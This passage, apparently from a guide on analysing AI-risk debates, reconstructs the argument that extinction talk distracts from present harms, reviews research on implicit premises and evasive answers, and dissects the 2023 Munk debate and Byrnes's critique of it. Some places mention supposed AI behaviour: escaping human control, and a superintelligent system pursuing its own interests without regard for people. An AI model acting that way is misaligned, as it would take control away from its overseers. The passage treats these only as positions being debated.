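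Someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has good reason to follow Charmides, but Lysis's approach is safer for finding out where two speakers disagree. Suppose an analyst charitably improves Schmidt's argument by adding that every copy of an AI system will have an off switch that no software can override. If a critic had answered Schmidt by talking about copies on other networks, this addition would make the critic look evasive, even though the answer was a fair reply to what Schmidt said.

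Too much fidelity causes the opposite problem. If the analyst adds nothing, any critic can defeat Schmidt's argument by pointing out that people who try may not succeed, when he obviously thought they would. Brun and Betz would add a premise only if the speaker could have left it out because it was obvious in that context. If there is no such premise, the analyst should record the argument as weak.

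### The Distraction Argument

A common complaint in the media is that talk about extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it from a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and by Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, which MIT Technology Review reported. Their standard form, lightly reworded, is:

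1. Talk about existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - (a) hype and investment in AI increase;
   - (b) tech executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
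3. So it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The argument is valid, but Premise 2 is the logical minimum needed to reach the conclusion. It doesn't explain why the four effects amount to a distraction.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk about existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they think that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. A defender of the argument could reply that ChatGPT need not have been the only cause. The editorial in *Nature* claimed that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, and a government may well not want only its rivals to have a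 technology that sounds powerful enough to end the world. This is plausible, but showing that it happened would take evidence about what moved governments or investors.

The objection about tech executives is that they are not alone, since academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy discussions too, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. A defender could answer that a list of signatures doesn't show whom ministers listen to. The tobacco comparison doesn't settle much either, because a company might play down its product's current harms while emphasizing possible future ones.

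Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, which suggests an effort to limit talk about all kinds of harm. Someone who thinks companies do steer discussion towards future risks could reply that Google had little choice once the images were public, and that neither case shows what companies emphasise when they can choose the subject.

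As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The defender has a better reply here, since even a vetoed bill has taken up legislators' time. Swoboda and colleagues also acknowledge that the UK's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. They say this is to be expected of an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of air pollution. That may explain the emphasis, but it doesn't show that the emphasis did no harm.

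Premise 1 asserts all four effects together, so an objector can refute it by disproving just one. The critics would probably be content with any of the four. A more charitable version would say "at least one of these effects", which an objector could refute only by disproving all four.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute premise 2, arguing that attention is not a fixed quantity. They cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown as concern about existential risk rose, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. A defender of the premise could reply that ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI. Interest in present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues raise the same doubt about cause and effect when they discuss investment, and it is just as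 reasonable here.

They concede that the effects could lead to "some" distraction in practice. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do nothing about existential risk, so people who worry about different risks may want to spend money differently. The conclusion doesn't specify an amount of distraction, so this concession comes close to granting it. Whether the distraction is large is still in dispute. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests that attention to present harms did not collapse, which rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

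### Another argument in the same words

Swoboda and colleagues say that they did not aim for exegetical accuracy and do not attribute the premises to particular people, so the standard form may not match what a given speaker argued. They quote several critics, including Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. In a 2024 interview with El País, she called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She didn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Focusing entirely on existential threats, she said, "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

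The quoted passage contains nothing about investors, executives or legislators. A reconstruction that stays closer to it would be:

1. AI is very unlikely to escape control and destroy humanity. (stated)
2. Other things are really important right now. (stated)
3. The attention people give to existential threats takes attention away from those things. (stated)
4. People should not let a very unlikely danger take attention away from what is really important now. (implicit)
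5. So people should give existential threats less attention. (implicit conclusion)

Premise 3 departs slightly from Mitchell's words. She spoke of putting "all the focus" on existential threats, which would by definition leave none for anything else. She presumably meant the attention those threats actually receive.

The dispute is now about AI, whereas the Distraction Argument leads to one about media and politics. Pichai's apology and Newsom's veto have no bearing on this argument, and Grunewald's figures bear only on premise 3. Someone who fears a catastrophe would challenge premise 1 and Mitchell's reason for it, that a superintelligent system would care about human values. Proving that extinction talk distracts nobody would refute the Distraction Argument but would not affect Mitchell's estimate of the risk.

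Premise 4 is not the only way to complete the argument either.

| Implicit premise | What the two sides would then dispute |
|---|---|
| A very unlikely danger should not take attention away from what is really important now | How to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against harm that is already happening |
| People should not set priorities on the basis of speculation | How much evidence a warning needs before people act on it |
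| Dealing with present harms would also reduce the existential risk | Whether measures that work on today's systems would work on later ones |

Carla, who puts the risk at 1 per cent, could agree with Mitchell that a catastrophe is very unlikely and still reject the premise in the first row, because 1 per cent of everyone is a great many people. The second row would instead make Mitchell an ally of Vermeer, who objects to untestable assumptions. Mitchell's words support both readings, since she said "unlikely" and "speculative" together. A faithful reconstruction can't use the third row, because nothing she said supports it, though a charitable analyst might prefer it as the version that may be most persuasive to someone who fears extinction.

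### How consistently people supply missing premises

Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, tested how much people agree on an argument's missing premises when nobody tells them how to supply them. They took 500 pairs of claims from online debates about marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama. Each pair contained a user's claim and a more general claim that earlier annotators had matched to it. Three annotators independently wrote the premises needed to get from one to the other, or declined if they thought the claims didn't match.

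The three annotators wrote an average of 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises per pair, and their premises shared only 32 per cent of their words. One annotator declined 14.5 per cent of the pairs and another declined 1.2 per cent. In one pair, a user wrote that marijuana causes paranoia and would bring about a third world war, and the general claim was that legalising it causes crime. One annotator used six premises to link the drug to paranoia, war, aggression and crime. Another wrote a single premise, that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime. Someone who thinks that paranoid people don't start wars could dispute the first version but not the second.

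Word overlap exaggerates the disagreement, because two people can express the same premise in different words. But Boltužić and Šnajder also disagreed when they sorted 50 of the premises into facts, values and policies, with a kappa of only 0.42. They classed 85 per cent as factual, and when one category is that common, a few differences are enough to make kappa low. Those differences still matter for AI risk debates, where an analyst needs to know whether an unstated premise is about facts or values. Boltužić and Šnajder acknowledge that they could not recover the premises the original users had in mind.

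Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, tried to reduce the variation by giving people less freedom. They used reader comments from the *New York Times* and had crowdworkers work out the warrant, the unstated claim that connects a reason to a conclusion. Crowdworkers first invented a warrant that would make the same reason support the opposite conclusion, then changed it as little as possible to make it support the original conclusion. One commenter wrote that declawing cats should be illegal because they need their claws for defence. The reason would support the opposite conclusion if most house cats faced no enemies, so the commenter's warrant is that most house cats do face enemies.

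The same method works on Schmidt's argument. "People would notice" would support pessimism if, by the time they noticed, they depended on the system too much to turn it off. Reversing that condition gives a premise missing from both earlier candidates: people would notice while they could still do without the system.

Habernal and colleagues started with 5,000 comments and ended with 1,970 reasons, each with a correct and an incorrect warrant. When 173 people chose between the two, they were right 79.8 per cent of the time on average, or 90.9 per cent if they had extensive training in reasoning. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the average is about 0.6 when corrected for chance in the same way as kappa. The best neural network tested scored 56 per cent and a simple language model did no better than guessing, though these two results are now only of historical interest.

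Choosing between two warrants is much easier than writing one, however, and an analyst of an AI risk debate has to write them. Habernal and colleagues dropped or corrected items on which the workers disagreed about the answer, and they don't report how often two people wrote the same warrant.

Recent language models can produce a complete reconstruction, but someone still has to choose among the possible ones. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) presents a method that lets the user choose whether a model fills the gap in an argument with one, two or three steps. The user therefore sets the number of premises, which varied widely among Boltužić and Šnajder's annotators.

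Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, had a language model reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns and other sources, more than half of them written by language models. On average, 41 per cent of the reconstructed premises were implicit. They also compared their system with an older one designed for peer reviews. The older system's reconstructions were all logically valid, but they won only 21.4 per cent of the comparisons on faithfulness to the original text, excluding ties. The older system often turned arguments that made a conclusion probable into ones presented as proof. Passing a validity check is therefore poor evidence that a reconstruction is faithful. The faithfulness figure needs some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the two systems and judged the comparisons. In a human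 check, 89.5 per cent of its judgements were correct.

There is some evidence that decomposition helps people and models agree once the premises are fixed. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) studied criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers in *ReviewScore*. They noticed that human raters disagreed about a criticism when it mixed true and false premises or rested on an unstated false premise. A language model reconstructed the criticisms, and 15 graduate students and eight models then judged whether they were factually correct. The models agreed with the students significantly more often about single premises than about whole criticisms.

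But the students and the models all judged the same reconstruction, so the study doesn't show whether two analysts working separately would have found the same premises. In Mitchell's argument, the premises an analyst finds determine whether the dispute is about values or evidence.

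## Replies that do not answer the point

Whether a remark counts as an answer can also depend on an unstated premise. Ben's remark about today's chatbots is relevant to Ana's claim only if he expects later systems to share their limits. An analyst has to know which question was under discussion when the speaker replied before calling the reply non-responsive.

Linguists use the term "question under discussion" for the question that participants are jointly trying to answer at a given point in a conversation. Craige Roberts (2012), in *Information Structure in Discourse*, treats a contribution as relevant if it at least partly answers that question or belongs to a strategy for answering it. Debates about the future need a looser standard, because almost nothing a speaker can say would settle whether extinction will happen. A workable standard is to count a reply as responsive if its truth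 would make one of the possible answers more or less likely, or if it openly challenges the question, and as non-responsive otherwise.

Suppose a host asks Ben, "Is there a serious chance that AI will end humanity this century?"

| Ben's reply | What the reply does | Responsive? |
|---|---|---|
| "People are losing their jobs to it right now." | Takes up a different question | No |
| "Nobody has proved that it will." | Denies a stronger claim, that extinction is certain | No |
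| "Anything is possible." | Grants a weaker claim, that the chance is above zero | No |
| "Nobody can put odds on that, because nothing like it has ever happened." | Rejects the question and gives a reason | Yes |

The first reply is an evasion if Ben understood the question and chose not to answer it, and an unnoticed change of subject if he thought he was answering. A transcript seldom shows which, because the words are the same in both cases, although it helps if the host repeats the question and Ben again doesn't answer it. Without such evidence, "change of subject" is the safer label because it doesn't imply that he avoided the question deliberately.

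The second and third replies are harder to recognize as non-answers because they use most of the same words as a real answer. The fourth may be wrong, but Ben gives a reason the host can argue with, and the conversation then moves to whether anyone can estimate such a chance. Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions is the same kind of rejection.

Two checks help an analyst avoid labeling too many replies non-responsive. The first is to look for an unstated premise that would connect the reply to the question, and to accept it only if the speaker has given some sign of holding it. The second is to compare the reply with the previous turn as well as with the motion, because a reply to an opponent's digression is still responsive.

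### Research on non-answers

Janet Beavin Bavelas and colleagues (1990), in *Equivocal Communication*, studied what people say when every direct answer would have bad consequences. In one scenario, a friend has sent someone a gift they dislike and asks whether they like it. Saying yes would be a lie, and saying no would hurt the friend. Judges rated the replies on four scales: how clear the content was, how far it was the speaker's own opinion, how far it was addressed to the person asking, and how directly it answered the question. People equivocated more in these situations than when a direct answer had no bad consequences. Bavelas and colleagues therefore attribute equivocation more to the situation than to the speaker's character.

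*How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews*, by Peter Bull and Kate Mayer (1993), analyses eight television interviews from the 1987 British general election, four with Margaret Thatcher and four with Neil Kinnock. By their count, Thatcher answered 37 per cent of the questions and Kinnock 39 per cent. They sorted the non-replies into 30 forms in 11 groups: ignoring the question, acknowledging it without answering, questioning it, attacking it, attacking the interviewer, declining to answer, making a political point, answering incompletely, repeating an earlier answer, claiming to have answered already, and apologising.

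Bull and Mayer count attacks on the question as non-replies, including objections that it is speculative, rests on a false premise or misses the important issue. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how often politicians answer what they are asked. But someone who thinks a question rests on a false premise ought to say so. Under the definition above, an open objection of this kind is responsive, so an analyst using Bull and Mayer's typology on an AI debate would find more non-responsive replies than one using that definition.

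More recently, researchers have tried to automate the judgement. In *"I Never Said That"*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of more than 3,000 questions and answers from interviews with US presidents and sorted the answers into three classes and nine types.

| Class | Types |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit answer |
| Ambivalent reply | Implicit answer; answer that is too general; partial answer; dodging (ignoring the question); deflection (starting on topic, then making a different point) |
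| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer; claiming ignorance; asking for clarification |

Each type belongs to one class, so annotators who agree on an answer's type also agree on its class. Their raw agreement on classes therefore can't be lower than on types.

The dataset became the basis of CLARITY, a shared task at SemEval-2026, a yearly competition for language-processing systems. The best system reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the three classes and 0.68 on the nine types. F1 combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The score on the nine types is more relevant here because they separate implicit answers from dodges. Stage debates would probably be harder still, because a debater may be answering a motion that the host read out an hour earlier, while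 in an interview the question usually comes directly before the answer.

### The 2023 Munk debate

The motion on 22 June 2023 was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Quebec research institute Mila, argued for it in Toronto. LeCun, who then worked at Meta, and Mitchell argued against it. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements.

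Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, tried a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being, and promised a ballot by email. A reader's comment under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the final count as 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of three points and a win for the side against the motion.

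That swing is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Nobody has published how many people returned the emailed ballot, and those who returned it may differ from those who voted in the hall. Even with a perfect count, a majority tends to shrink if both sides are equally open to persuasion, because it has more people who can switch. If about 9 per cent of each side had switched, 67 per cent would have become 64. The vote also can't show whether the speakers answered each other, since an audience can find a reply persuasive without noticing that it missed the point.

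Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, shows the order of the turns. It often omits the speaker's name and sometimes gets it wrong ("John" for Yann), so some attributions below are based on what the speaker argued. The Hub (2023) published verbatim interviews that Griffiths recorded with the debaters before the debate.

Even the size of the risk in dispute was unclear. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". These statements pass the joint-tenability test, because a chance of one in a hundred million is both negligible and above zero. The two men do disagree. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* puts Tegmark's estimate above 10 per cent and LeCun's at about the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. But Tegmark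 chose to defend only the claim that the risk is above zero, which LeCun's "negligible" doesn't deny.

This also put the sceptics in the kind of situation that Bavelas studied. In his closing statement, Tegmark urged the audience to vote for the motion if they thought the probability was at all above zero. By that rule, a sceptic who honestly gave a small number would have lost. During the discussion, a speaker against the motion, evidently Mitchell, found it hard to give a probability, would not claim that it was zero, and called it quite low. An analyst could call this an evasion, but someone who had no number and knew how her opponents would use one might give the same answer.

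### Five ways of talking past each other

Five days after the debate the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published a list of five ways in which he thought the two sides had talked past each other:

1. **Efforts to solve the problem.** LeCun thought there was no existential risk because people will solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it.
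2. **Dates and language models.** All four speakers and the moderator drifted into how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models could become dangerous. The motion mentions neither.
3. **Signals of approval and disapproval.** Both sides made real arguments, but in ways that also told the audience whom to like and whom to distrust.
4. **Policy.** The speakers kept moving from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it.
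5. **Priorities.** Mitchell argued that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now.

Byrnes says he is firmly on the side of the motion. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10 per cent, and when a reader pressed him, he gave a figure above 50 per cent within 30 years. He also says he tried not to write a list of his opponents' mistakes, and he does sometimes criticize his own side, complaining for instance that Bengio came close to conceding that people should worry only if dangerous AI is less than 20 years away. But his first item is mainly about LeCun's argument and his fifth is entirely about Mitchell's, so his list, like anyone's, needs checking against the record.

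His third item is the hardest to check, because tone largely disappears from a summary. People who watched the same recording disagreed about Mitchell's tone. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* describes her as arrogantly dismissive, while one of its readers thought she came across as confident and probably benefited from it.

### Did dates and language models change the subject?

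Byrnes is right that the motion contains no date. He points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. Discussion of dates nevertheless ran through the evening. In outline, the turns went like this:

- Bengio's opening statement put machines as intelligent as people a few years to a few decades away.
- Mitchell's opening statement denied that AI poses an existential threat in the near future.
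- Tegmark's rebuttal asked for a nuanced discussion of how likely superhuman intelligence is to emerge.
- Mitchell recalled that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had made similar predictions, which turned out to be wrong.
- Tegmark asked LeCun and Mitchell how likely machines were to take over most human tasks within 20 years.
- Mitchell described the issue as whether there is a reasonable risk to civilisation "in the foreseeable future", in the summary's phrase.
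- Late in the discussion a speaker for the motion argued that superhuman AI would disempower people whether it came in five years, 20 years or even 300.

Whether Mitchell changed the subject depends on which question she was answering. If it was the motion, she addressed a narrower claim by saying "not in the foreseeable future". But Tegmark's rebuttal had asked how likely superhuman intelligence was to emerge, and her remark about failed predictions is a direct response to that. He had also asked about a 20-year period before she spoke of the foreseeable future. The speaker who mentioned 300 years at least partly noticed the shift, because that speaker separated the size of the danger from its date.

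The wording of the motion also allows Mitchell's reading. "Poses" is in the present tense, and someone could reasonably take it to mean that current research is heading towards a catastrophe. The meteor in Byrnes's example is already on its way, and Mitchell denies that superhuman AI is. One of Byrnes's readers added that several space agencies could publish independent calculations of a meteor's path, whereas nobody can do this for AI. It might be more accurate to say that Mitchell answered a time-limited version of the motion without first saying that she was limiting it.

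The limits of language models are a different case, because for LeCun they are part of the argument. He told Griffiths that language models of the ChatGPT kind are "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who expects them to reach human-level intelligence as they grow should regard the result as unsafe too. He doesn't expect that. He thinks they lack essential components, and he bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. Set out as premises, his reasoning looks something like this:

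1. AI systems with human-level intelligence will not be language models of the present kind. (stated)
2. They will have a design that engineers can control. (stated as a bet)
3. So the dangers of language models are no reason to expect human-level AI to be dangerous. (implicit conclusion)

Someone who attacks premise 1 is therefore attacking LeCun's case for safety. Mitchell uses doubts about language models to support a different conclusion, that superhuman AI is a long way off. An analyst who labelled every remark about language models a digression would leave both arguments out of the reconstruction.

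### Did policy change the subject?

Byrnes wrote that all four debaters and the moderator kept moving to policy and that nobody seemed to notice. He thinks the question of how large the risk is should be kept separate from the question of what policy to adopt, and offers himself as an example. He believes the risk is very large but weakly opposed the ban on large training runs that others had recently proposed.

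The summary shows the debate drifting from its motion. LeCun used part of his opening statement to argue for open-source AI. Bengio's rebuttal compared AI companies with fossil fuel companies that had hidden the damage they did, and called on governments to step in. The next speaker objected that the debate was about whether AI poses an existential threat, not whether it causes problems or harm. Later someone argued that companies should have to prove a powerful AI system is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must with a new medicine. This was followed by another reminder that the motion concerned an existential threat.

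At least twice, then, someone pointed out that the discussion had strayed from the motion. Byrnes could fairly reply that both reminders were about the size of the harm, and that neither told the other side to stop recommending policies. On this evidence, he was right that the discussion drifted, but perhaps slightly unfair about how completely people failed to notice.

Byrnes's claim that policy is irrelevant to the motion is weaker. He is right that what governments *should* do about AI is a separate question, but the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on what governments and companies *will* do. LeCun was explaining why he expects no catastrophe when he cited existing rules for automated driving as an example of how society keeps technology safe. The drug comparison could likewise support the opposite conclusion, if the speaker meant that nobody currently has to prove that AI is safe.

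*Munk Debate on AI* suggests that the organisers should have chosen a motion about slowing down AI research or releasing the most advanced models as open source. LeCun and Tegmark would certainly have answered each other more directly. But a debate about slowing down would have revealed less about how likely each thinks a catastrophe is.

### "We will solve it"

LeCun's main argument is the hardest to classify. He told Griffiths that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. He said that engineers will start with systems much less intelligent than people, which they can switch off, and build up from there, and that they won't build a more capable system if they can't find a way to make it safe.

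On stage, Bengio replied that LeCun had been proposing solutions to the safety problem, "Which means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed." This sounds decisive because, if there is a problem to fix, the motion seems true, and LeCun has only explained how he would deal with the threat he is supposed to be denying.

Byrnes makes LeCun's answer look more reasonable with a comparison to city fires. Fires seldom spread through whole cities, because fire codes and fire departments stop them. An outside observer can therefore say that such fires are not much of a problem in practice, while the head of the fire department, whose work keeps it that way, has to treat them as extremely serious. Neither is wrong about fires, but they differ over whether to take the firefighting for granted.

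The word "risk" can mean two things here. Risk₁ is the chance of catastrophe if nobody makes any special effort to prevent it, and risk₂ is the chance given everything people will actually do. If risk₁ is 20 per cent and people's efforts would prevent 99 out of 100 such catastrophes, risk₂ is 0.2 per cent. Two people could agree on all these figures and still vote differently on the motion, because one is alarmed by risk₁ while the other considers risk₂ and finds it too low to be alarming. Their dispute about the motion would be verbal in Chalmers's sense.

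Bengio's answer refutes the claim that risk₁ is zero, but not the claim that risk₂ is negligible, which seems to be what LeCun meant. On this reading, LeCun's reply does address the point, since the efforts people will make obviously affect whether AI ends humanity. Bengio's answer then misses LeCun's point, although it does force LeCun to say which risk he means.

Jonah Wilberg, one of Byrnes's readers, asked whether LeCun then agrees that there is an existential risk and only considers it less likely. Wilberg also doubted the comparison with fire, because LeCun helps to build AI and so is hardly an outside observer. LeCun seemed to him more like a fire chief who thinks the job is easy, arguing with one who thinks it is hard.

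In his answer, Byrnes partly moved away from his own first item. If everyone jumped off a cliff at once, humanity would be extinct, but nobody calls this an existential risk or campaigns against it, because it won't happen. Byrnes suspects that LeCun sees AI similarly and expects people and institutions to avoid the catastrophe by doing what they normally do. He also thinks LeCun considers the technical problem really easy, with an obvious solution.

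The interview supports the first half of this better than the second. LeCun called the work "a difficult, arduous engineering project", and said of his own design that nobody had built it, so nobody knew whether it worked. But he expects ordinary incentives to get the work done. He argued that people won't want dangerous machines, so nobody without bad intentions has a reason to build them. He mentioned nuclear-powered cars and rockets as promising technologies that people gave up because they were too dangerous.

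Tegmark, in his own interview, said almost the opposite about incentives: "commercial pressures have just thrown all our wisdom out the window". Researchers had long advised against connecting powerful AI systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, and companies had done both. David Krueger, commenting on the debate, gave an economic reason to expect more of this. Safety from extinction is a common good, so a company that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, and we should expect companies to provide too little of it.

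These two claims can be stated without the word "risk". LeCun holds that if developers find they can't make a powerful AI system safe, they will not build it. Tegmark's remarks imply that commercial pressure may well lead them to build it anyway. Nobody could consistently hold both views, so the two men really do disagree about what companies will do. Neither was replying to the other when he made these remarks, but LeCun's answer on stage depends on his claim about developers.

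An analyst should therefore mark the reply as responsive and record that the two sides also used "risk" in different senses. Marking it non-responsive would hide their best-documented disagreement. Byrnes thought this item added only a little to the confusion.

### The readers' objections about distraction

Byrnes spends more effort rebutting the complaint about distraction than on any of his other four items. He gives three reasons for disliking it. First, by the same logic every problem would distract from every other, and climate change would distract from obesity. Second, present and future problems with AI overlap, because in both cases people struggle to see how a large trained model works. Third, people who make the complaint assume that the motion is false when they ought to be arguing that it is. If the chance of extinction is above 10 per cent, it deserves attention even if that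 does some harm to other causes.

One reader rejected the first reason. He wrote that priorities matter a great deal, and that a government would deserve criticism if it spent billions on rescuing one man from Mars while neglecting cheaper ways to save lives. He added that people with bad motives often promote unimportant controversies to distract from more serious matters. Demanding sensible priorities for public attention is therefore legitimate, even if hardly anyone does it consistently.

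Byrnes conceded that trade-offs are real, since someone who gives a tenth of their income to climate causes can't give the same money to research on heart disease. But a serious comparison would have to include the probability of extinction, and the result would be very different at 10 per cent than at nearly zero. So the argument about priorities depends on the question in the motion. He also said he had left this out because he didn't think Mitchell was trying to compare causes in that way. He later added that promoting a cause also raises the standing of the people associated with it, which partly supports the objection because groups compete for standing as they do for money.

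The objection succeeds against Byrnes's first reason but does little to weaken his third. Whether the third applies to Mitchell depends on how she used the complaint about distraction. In her opening statement she first argued against two routes to extinction. She said that a superintelligent machine that misunderstood our wishes would lack the common sense that intelligence requires, and that terrorists using AI would still face all the obstacles that a complex society puts in their way. If those arguments work, the motion is false for reasons unrelated to distraction, and her remark about distraction describes the harm a mistaken vote would do. This isn't circular, because the distraction isn't her reason for thinking that the risk is small.

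Even as a warning about the harm of exaggerating the threat, the complaint doesn't bear on whether the motion is true. It would be a good reply to "does it matter if we exaggerate the threat?" but not to "does AI pose an existential threat?" Mitchell returned to the complaint in her closing statement.

### Byrnes's proposed cruxes

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would also change a person's answer to the main question. Byrnes proposed one for LeCun and four propositions he would try to put to Mitchell.

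LeCun has proposed a design for a human-level AI that is meant to serve people. Byrnes thinks, for technical reasons, that it would instead produce an AI that pursued its own interests with no regard for humanity. Byrnes expects that if LeCun agreed, several of LeCun's other arguments would fail too. One is that good people with powerful AI will defeat bad people with powerful AI, which requires someone to know how to build powerful AI that does what good people want.

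The interview gives some reason to doubt that this is a crux on its own. LeCun also argues that people won't build what they can't make safe. If he lost faith in his design, he could rely on that argument and still vote against the motion. To change his vote, Byrnes would probably have to persuade him about the incentives too.

The propositions for Mitchell are these:

- Nobody should be 99 per cent sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away.
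- Thirty years still belongs to the foreseeable future, as climate policy and city planning show.
- A system can understand what people value without sharing those values.
- Something can be an existential risk even if nobody has a validated mathematical model to prove it. Byrnes imagines astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships approach the Earth. They would have no such model either, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible.

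The first two together count against "not in the foreseeable future". They would probably lower Mitchell's confidence without changing her vote, because it could fall from 99 per cent to 90 and she could still regard the motion as speculation. The fourth removes an objection but gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

The third comes closest to Mitchell's argument that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand what they really wanted. One reader of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought her opponents had missed the chance to reply that such a machine might understand and not care. But in the summary, a speaker makes nearly that point during the open discussion, arguing that it is naive to expect an AI to care about people merely because it is more intelligent. The reply came well after Mitchell's opening statement, so a listener could easily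 have failed to connect the two.

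## Positions attributed to people who do not hold them

A listener who missed the late reply to Mitchell could sincerely report that nobody had answered her. Similarly, people sometimes misreport their opponents' views from malice, but often they weren't listening or remember badly. Such a report is a misattribution whatever the motive, so an analyst can identify one without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

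### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

A misattribution that makes an opponent easier to refute is usually called a straw man. Aikin and Casey (2017) distinguish three forms in *Straw man*.

In the representational form, a speaker distorts what an opponent said and refutes the distortion. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) gives an example in which Philo reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to change its stressful and expensive job interviews. Sophia replies that abandoning the system completely would be undesirable, which nobody had suggested.

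A weak man is an opponent's real but weakest argument, treated as the whole case. A supporter of local food might say that it saves transport fuel, needs less petroleum-based fertiliser and helps local farmers. A critic who refutes only the transport point, and then calls the movement ludicrous, has not answered the other two reasons. People do the same to whole camps when they search comment threads for the silliest person who holds a view and present that person as typical.

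A hollow man is an invented view attributed to a vaguely described opponent, often after the words "some say". The columnist Peggy Noonan once made up an absurd speech about abortion and attributed it to "some left-wing men", without naming any of them.

Ana's claim that AI could end humanity could suffer all three.

| Form | What Ben might say | What would correct him |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | "Ana thinks today's chatbots are about to kill us." | Ana's own words |
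| Weak man | "Someone on her side says we'll all be dead by Christmas, so the worry is silly." | Better arguments from the same side |
| Hollow man | "Some people think their toaster is plotting against them." | A search that finds no such people, which is never conclusive |

A weak man argument is difficult for an analyst because every quotation in it may be accurate, even though it falsely suggests that the person quoted speaks for everyone else.

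*Don't Feed The Trolls* holds that these moves are fallacious only when a speaker uses them to end a discussion too early or to make an opponent look incompetent. A music teacher who compares a student's playing to a tortured cat is exaggerating, but she wants the student to improve. An analyst should therefore record separately whether an attribution is accurate and whether the speaker used it unfairly.

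Strengthening a person's argument can also attribute to them a view they don't hold. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls this an iron man. In a 2012 television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer correctly pointed out that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by saying that tax rates were much lower at the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start. That is a better claim, but Cantor hadn't made it, and substituting it made the interviewer seem wrong. An analyst who "steelmans" one side of an AI debate can likewise make the other side's accurate replies seem wrong.

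### Implications that an opponent rejects

It is fair to argue that someone's view leads to a conclusion they don't want. Bengio did this at the Munk debate when he said that LeCun's proposed solutions meant there was a problem to fix. LeCun could answer by disputing that inference. If Bengio had instead told the audience that LeCun admitted there was a problem, he would have been attributing a belief to LeCun, who would first have had to explain that he didn't hold it.

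"Your view implies that" is a claim about reasoning, not about what a person believes. The evidence of what someone believes is mostly what they have said or written. People's beliefs are often inconsistent, so an opponent may be wrong to reject an implication of their view, but that doesn't make the implication part of their position. In a reconstruction, the implication belongs among the critic's premises.

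Critics often leave out the word "implies", so the analyst has to look at the surrounding sentences. A critic who gives the steps from the opponent's view to the unwelcome conclusion is probably drawing an implication. If the critic just states the conclusion as what the other side thinks, the analyst should treat it as a report and check whether the other side holds that view.

### Checking an attribution

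The check goes like this:

1. Write down who attributes what to whom, and whether the speaker offers it as a report, an implication, a question or a joke.
2. Find the nearest statement by the person described or, for a camp, by several of its members. Their own words are better than a critic's summary.
3. Compare the strength of the two claims. Alexander's accusation against Pinker, for example, was stronger than the remark he cited for it.
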